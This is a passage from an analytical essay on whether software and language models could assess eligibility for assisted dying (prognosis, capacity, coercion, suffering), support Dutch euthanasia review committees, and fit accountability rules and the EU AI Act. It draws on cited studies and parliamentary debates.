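Software might have uncovered some of the facts that assessors missed in these cases. But an assessor must also judge whether the facts satisfy a legal standard, which the legislature often wrote in vague words. A forecast that a patient will die within six months can be checked by waiting, but no later event will show whether the assessor applied the legal standard correctly. Of the main eligibility criteria, prognosis seems the closest to a plain question of fact, so software has the best chance of judging it well.

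### How well doctors forecast death

The figures Lord Stevens gave the House of Lords come from *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life* (Orlovic, Droney and colleagues, 2023). The study used a London record system for patients with advanced illness, in which clinicians had picked each patient's likely prognosis from a list from "days" to "years". The list did not define its terms, so the researchers took "weeks" to mean 14 to 59 days and "months" to mean 60 to 364. Clinicians picked the right category 62% of the time overall. Stevens's figure of 32% is for the patients they expected to live for "weeks" or "months".

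Doctors may well struggle with a six-month limit, as Stevens argued, but the study did not test one. Its scoring was also stricter than the law would be. If a doctor expected a woman to live for months and she died after five weeks, the study counted the prediction as wrong, although she would easily have met the limit. Of the people whom clinicians expected to live for months, 30% died sooner and 37% lived for more than a year. Only the second group would clearly have been wrongly approved under a six-month law.

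Forecasts that a patient would die within a year were more reliable. They came true for 30,726 of 42,840 people, or 72%. (The paper's text gives 77%, but it divides by a total that is 3,000 too low.)

Among people expected to live for months, survival varied greatly with the diagnosis. The median was 83 days for those with cancer, 220 for those with lung disease and 308 for those with heart disease. A six-month limit is therefore much harder to apply to a heart patient than to a cancer patient.

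Doctors also fail to foresee many deaths. Gupta, Burgess and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*, pooled studies of 68,829 patients in which clinicians said whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a year. The clinicians had foreseen 69% of the deaths that occurred in that time.

Doctors can look very accurate at predicting death if they wait until it is close. In the Netherlands, a patient used to qualify for a package of terminal care if a doctor expected death within 90 days. *Appropriate Timing of End-of-Life Care* reports that 87.6% of these patients died within 90 days, but half of them died within 15 days. Doctors had apparently certified many patients only when death was close. A cautious doctor could also delay certifying that a patient meets a six-month limit for assisted dying, and some patients would lose capacity before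 the doctor was sure. In New Zealand, which has such a limit, the practitioners interviewed for *Early experiences of the End of Life Choice Act 2019* all called it the hardest criterion to apply.

### How well software forecasts death

Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Temporal External Validation of a Parsimonious, Interpretable Machine Learning Model*, used records from Taiwanese care homes to predict which new residents would die within 180 days. They built the model on 23,901 people admitted from 2020 to 2023 and tested it on 6,216 admitted in 2024, of whom 1,781 died within 180 days. Given one resident who died and one who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 90% of the time. It used only information that care homes already record, such as recent hospital stays, weight, and how well residents can look after themselves.

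The model produces a percentage for each resident, and someone then has to choose the percentage at which a resident counts as likely to die. The choice changes the results a great deal:

| Cut-off | Deaths the model caught | Flagged residents who died |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86% | about 58% |
| 30% | 72% | 71% |
| 50% | 57% | 86% |

The 90% from Taiwan and the 32% from London don't show that software is better than doctors, because ranking two people is easier than placing one person in the right category. The residents were also frail but not necessarily terminally ill, and it is easier to tell a dying person from a fairly stable one than to tell apart two people with the same advanced cancer. The model did much worse with residents whose ability to look after themselves was declining, as it often is in people who ask for an assisted death. It ranked these residents correctly 71% of the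 time and predicted only about 3% of the 123 deaths among them.

Rare diseases are another difficulty, because software needs past cases to learn from. *Living and dying with Brenda Walker (and Motor Neurone Disease)* asks, in an editorial comment, whether assisted dying would be unavailable to people whose condition is too rare or unpredictable to forecast.

Most existing tools serve a purpose for which errors do less harm. In nine of the fifteen studies that Peerawong and colleagues reviewed, AI helped to identify patients who might need palliative care, often by forecasting death. A false alarm in that setting leads to a conversation that the patient did not yet need. None of this work compared how well doctors and software predict whether people who have asked for an assisted death will die within six months, so it cannot show which is more accurate.

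Assisted deaths would also distort the data used to train later models. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes a similar problem in intensive care, where doctors withdraw treatment they judge futile, and the resulting deaths then seem to confirm the judgment. Suppose a model predicts that a man in Oregon will live five months, and he has an assisted death in the second month. If the developers count this as a death within six months, the next version will learn that patients like him die quickly and will judge more of them eligible. If they exclude such cases, the next version will be trained without the kind of patient it is meant to assess.

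### A 40% chance and a "reasonable" expectation

Suppose developers overcome these problems and build a perfectly calibrated model, so that of every hundred patients given a 40% chance of dying within six months, forty do. A doctor uses it for a woman with pancreatic cancer, and it puts her chance at 40%. The law is worded like the failed English bill, which required that death from the illness "can reasonably be expected within six months". The doctor would still have to decide whether a 40% chance meets that requirement.

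Many people would take the phrase to mean that death is more likely than not, and would say she is ineligible. Lord Wolfson, a barrister, disagreed. According to Parallel Parliament, he told the Lords that he could reasonably expect rain tomorrow on a 30% chance, and that in public law a "legitimate expectation" need not be a probable one. On his reading, she could well be eligible. *Assisted death in eating disorders* reports that American laws require "reasonable medical certainty" that the patient will die within six months, and a 40% chance is far from certain. Even with a correct forecast, whether she qualifies depends on a threshold that is in neither the forecast nor the bill.

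More data would not supply the threshold. Imagine a hundred women with the same forecast. If doctors approve them all, they approve sixty who would have lived past the limit. If they refuse them all, they turn away forty who met it. Approval is the better policy only if a wrongful refusal is at least one and a half times as bad as a wrongful approval. More generally, if a wrongful approval does harm *A* and a wrongful refusal does harm *R*, doctors should approve a patient when the chance of death is above

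*A* / (*A* + *R*).

Someone who thinks a wrongful approval is twice as bad as a wrongful refusal should therefore want a threshold of 67%. The threshold would be 50% if the two were equally bad, and 20% if a wrongful refusal were four times as bad. The model can't estimate *A* or *R* from medical records, because *A* is how bad it is to lose months of life and *R* is how bad it is to suffer through months one did not want. A survey could find out what the public thinks, but a legislature would still have to decide whether to adopt the public's answer.

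Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's estimate is useful for an individual patient. In the Taiwanese test group, 28.7% of residents died within six months. A program that gave every resident a 28.7% chance of dying in that time would have been perfectly calibrated but useless, because it couldn't have distinguished residents at high risk from those at low risk. Two calibrated models can also give the same woman different chances of dying, such as 40% and 65%, if only one takes account of her latest scan.

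As Wolfson pointed out, the bill also did not make clear whether the six months assumed that treatment would continue. The woman's chance of dying in that time might be 40% with chemotherapy and 75% without it. A model can calculate both figures, but that does not settle which one the law requires. The bill required death to be a consequence of the illness, whereas the Taiwanese model forecasts death from any cause, so an 88-year-old man with a slow-growing cancer might reach 40% mainly because of heart problems.

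A legislature could close these gaps by requiring that death from the illness be more likely than not, given the treatment the patient is actually receiving. A good enough model could then mostly determine whether a patient meets this criterion, and a doctor who departed from its forecast would need a reason. Better forecasts would also make the choice of threshold matter less, because if a model could give almost everyone either a 2% or a 98% chance of death, few patients would fall between the rival thresholds. But Tsai and colleagues' results suggest that such forecasts are a long way off for people who are already declining.

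### Capacity

Doctors usually presume that an adult has capacity and test it only if they have reason to doubt it. For assisted suicide, many experts want a formal assessment in every case, according to the review *Assessment of decisional capacity*. Under a widely used definition, a patient has capacity if she can understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to her, reason about it and express a choice. Appreciation is easy to overlook, because a patient may be able to repeat everything the doctor has told him about his tumour and still not believe that he has one.

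*Assisted dying requests from people in detention* notes that, in practice, a psychiatrist usually judges capacity from a conversation and from experience. Wilson Jones, who gave second opinions on capacity for over twenty years, writes that senior clinicians often find that a patient lacks capacity after a junior doctor has found that the patient has it. She is drawing on her own experience rather than a count, but the disagreement matters because, according to her, the English bill would have let doctors one year out of medical school make both assessments.

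Structured interviews improve consistency. The best known is the MacCAT-T, in which the clinician explains the illness and the treatment options, asks the patient to explain them back, and scores the answers. *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* puts its usual length at 15 to 20 minutes. In a study of secure-hospital patients, *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time*, trained psychiatrists agreed almost perfectly on the scores (a kappa above 0.946, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But they interviewed the patients jointly, so they scored the same answers. Their agreement does not show that a patient would give the same answers to a different doctor a week later.

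The MacCAT-T also has no cut-off score, so two doctors can agree on every answer and still disagree about whether the patient has capacity. The interview mostly tests intellectual abilities. A deeply depressed woman may explain her illness perfectly but give no weight to the years she has left. *Forensic-psychiatric and medico-legal challenges in euthanasia and assisted suicide*, a review from June 2026, found few validated tools for judging capacity in assisted dying, and found that decisions tend to be more reliable when people from several professions assess the patient over time.

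The closest test of language models comes from Turkey. Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, gave three models from late 2025 written summaries of 234 adults whose legal capacity was before a court. Each model had to recommend full guardianship, one of three other measures, or no guardianship. The researchers compared the models' recommendations with those of a board of three specialists. The best model agreed with the board in 86.3% of cases, but a program that always recommended full guardianship would have agreed in 65.8%.

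The models were least accurate in 27 cases where the board had chosen a form of guardianship that old, disabled or seriously ill people can request for themselves. They were right about 30% of the time and mostly recommended full guardianship instead, partly because the summaries did not mention whether the person had made a request. The direction of the error is still worrying, because a system that mistook frailty for incapacity would refuse assisted dying to old and disabled people who were able to choose.

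Newer models would probably score higher on this test, but that would be weak evidence that they can judge eligibility. Specialists had already examined each person, and the summaries could include findings such as impaired insight and judgment. Choosing a legal category from those findings is easier than examining the person.

The Central Institute of Mental Health's *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* describes a German study in which ten language models and 108 clinicians looked for 100 possible signs of mental illness in three simulated psychiatric interviews. The two best models were right 72% of the time. The clinicians, most of them early in their careers, were right 68% of the time. The clinicians watched the interviews on video, while the models had only transcripts. The models more often marked a sign as impossible to assess, especially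 when it depended on seeing the patient, whereas the clinicians tended to infer an answer from incomplete information. An assessor of capacity should also be willing to say when the evidence is insufficient.

Recognising signs of depression is not the same as judging capacity, and nobody in either study was asking to die. Current models could very likely conduct a structured interview and score it consistently, which would make them useful as a second opinion, particularly where the first comes from an inexperienced doctor. But someone would still have to decide how well a patient must reason before she may choose to die, and whether that standard should be higher than the one for refusing dialysis.

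### What software could observe about pressure

To judge whether a request is voluntary, a good assessor sees the patient alone, asks how the idea arose, and talks to people who know her. Wilson Jones writes that coercion tends to come out when a patient has known and trusted a clinician for some time. Most assessors of assisted dying don't have time to build that trust.

Software could detect possible signs that a patient is under pressure. It could record what she says, how long she hesitates and whether her story changes between interviews, and with a camera it could detect a second person in the room. Lord Blencathra, arguing for assessments in person, mentioned a prosecutor in Michigan who realised during a video hearing that someone was coercing a victim of domestic abuse. He meant it as a warning about video, but the example also shows that a person can detect coercion over video.

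Medical records could show other signs. According to Westminster Brief, Lord Evans of Rainow described a slow form of abuse in which relatives stop encouraging an old woman to get up, wash and eat, and perhaps let her medication go wrong, until she seems to professionals to be declining naturally. Even if a single visit revealed nothing, three years of weights, prescriptions and missed appointments might show when the decline began and who had moved in the month before.

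All of these signs have innocent explanations. People may hesitate because they are tired or in pain, and they may lose weight because they have cancer. Other evidence, such as private messages or a recent change to a will, might be more informative, but a patient could reasonably object to having to let her phone be searched before her request is considered.

Developers would also struggle to find training examples. A model that forecasts death can learn from records of which patients died, but no comparable record shows which past requests were coerced. Doctors probably caught the more obvious cases, and the ones they missed are on file as free choices. Software trained on those files would learn to approve whatever doctors already approve. Researchers could hire actors to play coerced patients, but software that detects coercion in actors might miss it in a frightened patient who has had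 months to learn what to say.

If coercion is rare, even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 requests are coerced, and the software flags 90% of those but also 10% of the uncoerced requests. It would flag 108 people, of whom 9 had been coerced, and miss one person who had been. The software might still be well worth having if each flag led to a private conversation with a social worker, but if each flag led to a refusal, 11 of every 12 people refused would not have been coerced.

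Some cases would stay unclear even if the software missed nothing. Many dying people say they don't want to be a burden. One woman may say so because her daughter sighs whenever she asks for help, and another because she has always hated depending on anyone. A third may have both reasons. Software could record every sigh, but whether the sighs amount to undue pressure is a legal and moral question.

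### Why Dutch law relies on the doctor's conviction

Dutch law requires the doctor to be convinced that the patient's suffering is unbearable and has no prospect of improvement. *Do Doctors Differentiate Between Suicide and Physician-Assisted Death?* explains that since the Supreme Court's 1994 ruling in the Chabot case, the test has been how unbearable the suffering is, whatever its source. Doctors therefore can't judge eligibility by checking a list of diagnoses.

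The structure of Dutch law helps explain why a patient's eligibility depends on what someone else believes about her suffering. Patients in the Netherlands have no right to euthanasia and doctors have no duty to perform it, according to *Divergent Views and Experiences Regarding ‘Completed Life’ and Euthanasia in the Netherlands*. The due care criteria require the doctor to have good grounds for acting. The patient's word matters a great deal, since nobody else can feel what she feels. But if her word were enough, the doctor would have no reason to ask what lay behind it or whether something else might help.

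Suppose a program reported that a man's suffering was 93% likely to be unbearable. The figure would be hard to interpret, because no later event could confirm it. The law requires the doctor to be convinced, and the output could only be evidence for the doctor to consider. If the doctor had talked to the man for hours and was not convinced, the number would not make it lawful to go ahead. A doctor who was convinced, and had good reasons, could lawfully go ahead even if the program gave 20%.

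Software can measure some things that contribute to suffering, such as pain, poor sleep and how little a person moves, but these may be the wrong things to measure. A pain monitor could help a nurse treat a patient and still reveal little about why the patient wants to die. Wilson Jones cites a study of 92 terminally ill cancer patients in palliative care, which found no significant link between the severity of their pain and the strength of their wish for an earlier death. Depression and hopelessness were the strongest predictors of that wish.

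The requirement that there be no prospect of improvement depends more on facts. Software could estimate how often patients with a similar history improve on a treatment this patient has not tried. If the estimate is one in twelve, she and her doctor still have to decide whether it is reasonable to ask her to try the treatment.

### What imitating experts can validate

If nobody can check a judgment against the facts, a developer can train software to predict what experts would decide. The nearest clinical test of this idea is in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026), which modelled how doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals choose between continuing life-sustaining treatment, continuing it for a trial week, and withdrawing it.

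Doctors first helped the researchers list the factors that might matter. Of the 75 intensive-care specialists and trainees invited, 36 each judged 25 invented cases. The cases varied in twelve respects, including the patient's age, frailty, likely disabilities and values. A statistical model then estimated how much weight the doctors gave each one. A doctor who enters a patient's details sees what share of colleagues would probably make each choice. In the paper's example, 9% would continue treatment.

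If the patient would most likely find the expected disabilities unacceptable, the odds that a doctor would continue treatment rather than withdraw it fell about 27-fold. Each step up in age, from 40 to 55 to 70 to 85, cut the odds about sixfold. The doctors had said beforehand that the expected length of stay would matter, but they learned from the model that it made no significant difference to their choices.

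The model predicted doctors' choices only modestly better than chance, even on the decisions the researchers had used to build it. Their figures imply that it typically gave about a 45% chance to the option a doctor had chosen, where guessing among three options would give 33%. The researchers describe the fit as good, and it is by the conventions of their field.

The same method could easily be used to build a tool for judging eligibility for assisted dying. Someone could show a hundred Dutch doctors some invented requests for euthanasia and build a program that reports how many would be convinced. The requests would differ from the cases used here, in which the people had not asked to die and the descriptions named no disease. Each doctor here also judged a single moment, although real decisions about life support change from day to day.

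Such a program could predict what doctors like these would decide about cases described in this way. A doctor might re-examine a case after learning that 95% of colleagues would disagree with her, and the public might object if it learned how much age counts in these decisions. But the program could not show that the 95% were right. Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that their system might reinforce majority opinion, and note that in similar experiments the general public was more willing than doctors to withdraw treatment. A model of the public would therefore have given different advice, though it could have predicted the public's decisions as accurately as their system predicted doctors' decisions.

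A model that imitates experts also copies their faults. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, compared experts' and language models' decisions about how much support people with conditions such as autism should receive. The models reproduced the experts' bias and inconsistency. They also rated themselves as more intellectually humble than the experts did, but higher humility ratings did not go with more consistent decisions. A system that says it may be wrong is therefore not necessarily more reliable.

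The Turkish study has the same problem, because it measured success by agreement with a board. When experts disagree about a request, as Ontario's committee did about some, a system that imitated them perfectly would only show that they disagreed.

### Objections that accuracy would not answer

If an AI system were more accurate than any doctor at everything anyone can check, some objections to using it would disappear. People who want AI kept out because it makes mistakes would have to change their minds or explain why patients should bear the greater number of mistakes doctors make. A doctor who refused to look at a prognosis she knew to be more accurate than her own would be failing her patient.

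The objection about thresholds would still hold, but it is a reason for a legislature rather than a software company to choose the standard, not a reason for excluding AI from judging eligibility. The system could then apply that standard to the facts as well as anyone.

Voluntariness poses a deeper problem, because nobody could show that the system judged it more accurately than a doctor. To count the system's errors, researchers would need to know which requests were free, and if they had a reliable way to find out, assessors could use it too. Until someone finds one, it would be reckless to let software clear a patient on the untested claim that it is more accurate than any doctor.

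Even if an AI system were accurate, the Dutch rule would still require a doctor to be convinced. A country could require a score above some number instead, but that would be a different criterion, and the country should say so openly. Accuracy would also not satisfy people who demand a human judge or who object to assisted dying itself.

A perfect forecast would create a new objection. Suppose a woman in great distress will live for another 190 days. Today her doctor can honestly write "about six months", because no one can know better. With an exact forecast, the doctor would have to tell her to come back in a week. Some people would call that cruel and others would say the six-month limit was finally working as parliament intended, and better software could not settle that disagreement.

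## Whether AI can help review cases after a death

Software is more likely to help after an assisted death than before it. When a Dutch review committee considers the patient's suffering, it judges only whether the doctor's conviction about that suffering was reasonable. The committee works mainly from documents, which language models read well.

### How Dutch committees sort their cases

A file normally holds the doctor's report, the independent consultant's report, parts of the medical record, any written request and a statement from the municipal coroner. One of thirteen secretaries, all lawyers, reads it first. If the secretary has no questions about the case, he or she classes it as a straightforward notification, and the three committee members review it online, though they can still move it to a meeting. Otherwise, the members discuss it in person.

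In 2022, secretaries at the Dutch regional euthanasia review committees (Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie) classed 95.9% of notifications as straightforward and 4.1% as raising questions. In 2025, according to the committees, they classed 4.45%, or about 460 cases, as raising questions. Committee members added another 65, so about 525 cases went to a meeting.

Many of these needed no judgment from the secretary, because the committees always meet about certain kinds of case, such as those involving a minor, advanced dementia or a request that stems even partly from a psychiatric condition. Psychiatric conditions played a part in 254 notifications in 2025, more than half of the 460. A tick box on the form could identify those. AI could be more useful with the remaining 200 or so, and with the 65 that a secretary let through and a member stopped.

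The committees took an interest in AI because of their workload. They received 25,930 notifications from 2012 to 2016, according to *Euthanasia and assisted suicide for people with an intellectual disability*, and the yearly number has since about doubled. AI was one of the main topics at their 25th anniversary symposium in 2023.

A shortage of secretaries then made the problem worse. By the autumn of 2024 a verdict took 60 to 70 days, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2025), a record of questions from members of the Dutch parliament. The law allows six weeks, which can be extended once by another six. In 2025 the committees cancelled all their meetings for two months so the secretaries could concentrate on sorting. Sorting was therefore the bottleneck. Software might do it faster, but the committees cleared the backlog by hiring eight people, and in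 the second half of 2025 the average verdict took 32 days.

No Dutch committee appears to have tried AI since the symposium. The account of working methods in the 2025 annual report mentions a computer system that sometimes had problems, but no AI. The committees have saved time in other ways. According to the 2023 *Jaarverslag* (annual report) of the committees (RTE in Dutch), they had introduced shortened verdicts in psychiatric cases and had stopped routinely asking doctors who relied on a written request to explain themselves in person.

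Some politicians would resist going further. In 2025, members of the ChristenUnie, a Christian party, asked the government to agree that simplifying the review was not a solution to the rising number of cases. They also asked how long a committee member spends on a straightforward case. A program that reads every page could add much more to the review if members spend five minutes on such a case than if they spend an hour.

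### An experiment with 72 published reports

*Exploring the role of AI in classifying, analyzing, and generating case reports* (Spitale, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes what seems to be the first experiment on this kind of review. The researchers collected the 72 case reports that the Dutch committees had published in English. In 16 of these cases, the committees had found that the doctor broke the rules. The researchers tested whether three programs could tell if the committee had considered the euthanasia justified.

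The simplest program used logistic regression, a statistical method. It learned from some of the reports which words and short phrases went with which verdict, then classified the others. The second was a small language model used "zero-shot", meaning without training on euthanasia cases. The third was GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The first row of the table shows how a program would score if it always answered "compliant".

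| Method | Adverse reports caught, of 16 | Compliant reports wrongly flagged, of 56 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "compliant" | 0 | 0 | 78% |
| Logistic regression | 11 | 0 | 93.1% |
| Zero-shot model | 10 | 3 | 88% |
| GPT-4, after a change of prompt | 16 | 0 | 100% |

A program that always answered "compliant" would score 78%, because 56 of the 72 reports were compliant. On the real caseload of 2025, it would have been right more than 99.9% of the time without finding a single fault. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure here. A committee would want to know how many faults a program finds and how many false alarms it raises.

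GPT-4 did badly at first because the researchers asked it whether "everyone" agreed that euthanasia was justified, and it answered no whenever anyone in the report had disagreed, even if the committee had approved the case. When they asked about the committee instead, it got all 72 right. The correction was sensible, but they made it after seeing the mistakes and had no fresh reports to test the new wording on. The reports had also been on a public website for years, so they may have been in GPT-4's training data.

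A larger problem is that the reports contain the answer. Spitale and colleagues acknowledge that the committees write them after reaching a verdict, in order to defend it. A law student who reads a judge's reasons and then names the winner hasn't shown that she could have decided the case. Current models would almost certainly get all 72 right at the first attempt, but that would be equally weak evidence that they could review a file.

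Because difficult cases are scarce, the researchers also trained a model to invent some. Of its 50 cases, 30 were plausible, 10 were not, and 10 broke off before the end. One brought greenhouse gases into a discussion of brain death. A newer model would write more convincing cases, which could help train committee members. But a model trained on published verdicts will mostly invent the kinds of fault that committees already recognise, so its cases would do little to reveal the kinds they overlook.

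### When faults are rare

In 2025 the committees received 10,341 notifications and found fault in seven cases. The logistic regression program caught 11 of 16 faults when tested on published reports. If the committees had used it in 2025 and it had worked as well on real files, it would have found about five of the seven.

The program raised no false alarms in the experiment, but 56 compliant reports are too few to show that it never would. A common rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in *n* attempts, its highest plausible rate is 3/*n*, which here is 3/56, or about 5.4%. At that rate, the program would have flagged about 550 compliant cases, and fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would have been correct.

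About 550 needless flags is more than the roughly 525 cases that went to a meeting in 2025, and well above the roughly 420 that would have gone if the share had been the same as in 2022. If the program had replaced the secretaries, the committees might have held as many discussions as they do now and still missed two of the seven faults. If the committees had used both, the number of discussions could have doubled.

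The true rate of false alarms may be much lower. The committees publish many of their reports because doctors can learn from them, so the 56 compliant cases were probably harder to judge than a routine cancer case. GPT-4's perfect score is also hard to generalize from, because it had only 56 chances to raise a false alarm and 16 to miss an adverse report. By the same rule of thumb, a program that misses none of 16 adverse reports might still miss almost a fifth of them in the long run.

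Even 550 false alarms might be acceptable if a secretary only had to reread the file each time. At twenty minutes a file, that would take about 180 hours a year. Calling in the doctor each time would be much worse, since the committees recognise that such an interview can be a great burden. Another danger is automation bias, which would probably lead members to treat an unflagged file as safe and read it less carefully.

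But people had already found the five faults in this example. If the program flagged a real fault that the committee had missed, the calculation would count it as a false alarm. Comparing software with past verdicts can therefore show whether it would save work, but not whether it would improve the review.

### A better test

Spitale and colleagues suggest using the raw descriptions that committees discuss instead of published reports. A good test would use the original files, because published cases are a small and unusual selection. For 2012 to 2016, the committees' website had summaries of only 416 of 25,930 cases. Researchers have worked with unpublished cases before. *Reporting of euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide in the Netherlands* examined files from 2005, and *A closer look at regional differences in euthanasia practices in the Netherlands* used one committee member's own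 records of 3,700 cases.

The AI system should receive only what the secretary had when the file arrived. The researchers would have to remove the verdict and any later letters, because a letter asking the doctor to explain something shows that somebody had doubts. They should fix the model and its instructions before the test begins, and give the model the rules that applied when the patient died. The committees can now revise their code twice a year, so a doctor may have complied with the version in force in May but not the one in force in July. The system should run on the committees' own computers because the files contain medical records.

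Adverse verdicts would still be scarce. There were 44 from 2017 to 2022, according to MPs' questions in a Tweede Kamer (2023) document. There were only two in 2020 and seven in 2021, according to *25 jaar weloverwogen en zorgvuldig*, a talk by the committees' general secretary (Madunić, 2022). The researchers could make more examples by altering copies of compliant files, for instance by deleting the consultant's statement that they spoke to the patient alone. They could then see whether the software or a committee member noticed. But this would only test for faults the researchers had thought of.

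Looking for other faults would require a random sample of perhaps 1,000 files that the committees had approved. Two new panels, each with a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist, would review every file separately, without knowing the original verdict, the other panel's view or the software's output. They would apply the committees' own legal standard, so as not to fault a doctor merely because they would have refused the request themselves. Two panels are needed because one panel's disagreement with the original verdict might only show that reasonable people differ.

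If both panels found the same fault in ten of the 1,000 files, that would suggest about a hundred such cases a year, compared with the seven that the committees found. If they found none, the rule of thumb would put the highest plausible number at about 31 a year. Either result would be much better evidence than the present fault rate of whether Dutch doctors are careful or the committees miss faults, though only for faults that the files can show.

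The researchers would then compare the software's flags with the panels' findings. The panels have to review the files the software passed as well as those it flagged, or nobody would learn what it had missed. If it flagged something neither panel had noticed, the panels could review that file again. Finally, some committee members should review files with the software and others without it, because even software that finds more faults than people do could make its users less attentive.

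### Faults that might come to light

Software would probably be best at finding what a report leaves out. The committees complained in 2025 that consultants do not always record whether they spoke to the patient alone. A program could list every report from a given year that doesn't mention this. The committees would then know how common the omission was and could ask those consultants what had happened.

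An AI system could also find patterns that nobody would see in a single file. Suppose one consultant used the same paragraph about voluntariness in twenty reports, always for the same doctor. Each report might look thorough, and different committee members might have read them. The repetition wouldn't prove that the consultant failed to ask the patients, since people reuse wording they know the committee will accept, but it would be a good reason to ask how those conversations went.

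Other parts of a file are harder to compare. The study of the 2005 files found that doctors described fairly uniformly how they had informed the patient and carried out the euthanasia. Their accounts of the request, the suffering, the alternatives and the consultation varied more, partly because the patients' situations did. Software that looked for unusual files might therefore pick out doctors who write briefly rather than doctors who assess badly. The panels could check for this by seeing whether the short reports contained more faults.

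If the committees used such a program routinely, doctors would learn what it checked for. A doctor could have a language model draft a report that covered every point, and the program would flag nothing as missing. The committees would need to keep sending a random sample of approved files to independent panels to check whether the flags still identified cases with problems.

Neither the software nor the panels could find a fault that left no trace in the file. For a small part of the sample, the researchers could interview the consultant, the nurses and the relatives, with safeguards for everyone's privacy. A nurse might remember that the patient became quiet whenever her son came in, which neither doctor was there to see.

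## Who answers for the decision and the act

Somebody has to answer for any fault a review finds, and Lord Falconer used this point to argue in the Lords that the English bill already stopped machines from deciding. The bill required two doctors to each assess the patient, a panel to approve the request, and the doctor providing the assistance to check at that moment that the patient still met the conditions. According to Parallel Parliament, Falconer's "acid test" was that a doctor or panel member who failed in these duties could go to prison for up to five years, and "it is very difficult to imagine how you could put a machine in prison".

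Baroness O'Loan had found no restriction in the same bill on "non-human assessment and automated administration devices", as Parallel Parliament's *Debates between Lord Carlile of Berriew and Baroness O'Loan* (2026) records. They could both be right. The bill made particular people liable, but that did not limit how much of their work they could hand to software.

### What the test proves

Falconer's test identifies the person a court could punish, who may not be the person who made the decision. Suppose a program reads a patient's records, interviews her and reports that she has capacity and is under no pressure. The doctor meets her briefly, reads the report, finds nothing odd in it and signs. The case passes the test because a court could imprison the doctor for neglect of duty, even though the program in effect made the decision.

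It isn't clear that a doctor who relied on the program neglected anything. Earl Howe told the Lords that the first doctor had to be satisfied about the diagnosis, the prognosis, the patient's capacity and the absence of pressure. She could say that she was satisfied because the program is usually right. A court would then have to decide whether a doctor can satisfy herself by reading the program's conclusion, and Falconer's test would not help it decide.

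A better test would be whether the doctor's own judgment could have changed the result. She would need to have gathered some of the evidence herself and had the time and authority to disagree. A health service could also look at her record. If she has agreed with the software in all of her last 500 cases, somebody should find out whether the software is excellent or she has stopped deciding for herself.

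The test also doesn't explain why a different law would be wrong. Courts can't imprison a company, but they can fine it for bad decisions. A legislature could let an approved program decide and make its developer pay for the errors. This might even reduce errors, since a regulator can withdraw a faulty program from every clinic at once but can't do the same with a careless habit among doctors. Anyone who wants people to make the decision therefore needs a further reason. One such reason is that nobody can measure a program's errors in judging whether a request is voluntary, and a fine can only discourage errors that somebody can find.

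Holding the doctor liable would be unfair if a summary left out the nurse's note about a frightening son and she had half an hour to read a thousand pages. It would probably not prevent the next omission either. A prosecutor also has more reason to pursue a death than a refusal, so a nervous doctor might check only the software's "eligible" findings and accept "ineligible" ones without much thought. Nobody might then be held responsible for patients the software wrongly turned away.

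### Three uses under Dutch law

English law never had to settle these questions, because the bill failed. The Netherlands has had a statute since 2002, and *The prospects of using AI in euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) examines where AI would fit within it. That depends largely on how precisely the statute defines each person's role.

Dutch law describes the assessment loosely. The doctor must "be satisfied" that the request is voluntary and well considered and that the suffering is unbearable, but may use any tool to decide this. Van Kolfschooten concludes that AI decision support is possible. The Dutch medical association's guidelines are narrower, since they require the doctor to talk to the patient in person. If the patient can no longer speak, the doctor must look for her wishes in other forms of expression. Van Kolfschooten also considers software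 that predicts capacity from brain activity, which researchers have developed mainly for criminal justice, but doubts that doctors would want it. Dutch law generally holds doctors accountable for harm that their tools cause. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but if one caused harm, the patient's family would still sue the doctor who relied on it.

The rule about the second opinion is much stricter. The doctor must consult a second, independent physician, who has to meet the patient and then give a written opinion. An AI system is not a physician, so it cannot be the consultant.

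That leaves a gap lawmakers had no reason to foresee. If the first doctor and the consultant both use the same program, and it has misread the patient's records, the two doctors may make the same mistake even though they are independent of each other. In 2025 the review committees faulted a doctor for sitting silently in the room during the consultation. A program that had advised both doctors could influence the consultant more than that doctor did. The committees could deal with this without a new law by asking consultants to record which software they used and whether the first doctor had used it too.

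The statute requires the doctor to exercise "due medical care and attention" in ending the patient's life. Van Kolfschooten questions whether handing the task to a device can count as such care, and asks whether it would be fair to hold the doctor liable for what an autonomous machine did. She leaves both questions open.

Recent verdicts suggest that the committees would be strict. In two cases in 2025, they held that a supervised trainee may not perform part of the act, so it is hard to see how a robot could perform all of it. The best counterargument is that a trainee is a second person with a will of her own, whereas a machine that carries out one command is closer to an instrument in the doctor's hand. This argument holds for a device the doctor starts and can stop, but not for a system that chooses when to act.

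The law leaves the most room for AI in the review after a death. The statute does not specify how a committee's secretary should sort incoming cases, so van Kolfschooten thinks AI could help with the sorting or perhaps do it alone. The committee could also consult software before reaching a verdict. But parliament would have to amend the law to let software alone review the straightforward cases.

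About 95% of notifications are straightforward. If members approved all of these after a glance, a program that sorted them would in effect be deciding them, with no amendment. For now the members do check, since they sent 65 such cases to a meeting in 2025. A committee that automated its sorting should keep publishing that number, because a fall towards zero would be an early sign that the members had stopped checking.

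### How the EU AI Act would class each use

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for systems that pose higher risks. It has no provisions on assisted dying, but it covers every sector. Van Kolfschooten finds that its outright bans would probably not apply to a system that a doctor or committee used lawfully. Most of the uses she considers would instead count as high-risk, though by different routes:

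| Use | Route to "high-risk" | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that helps with diagnosis or prognosis | It is a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
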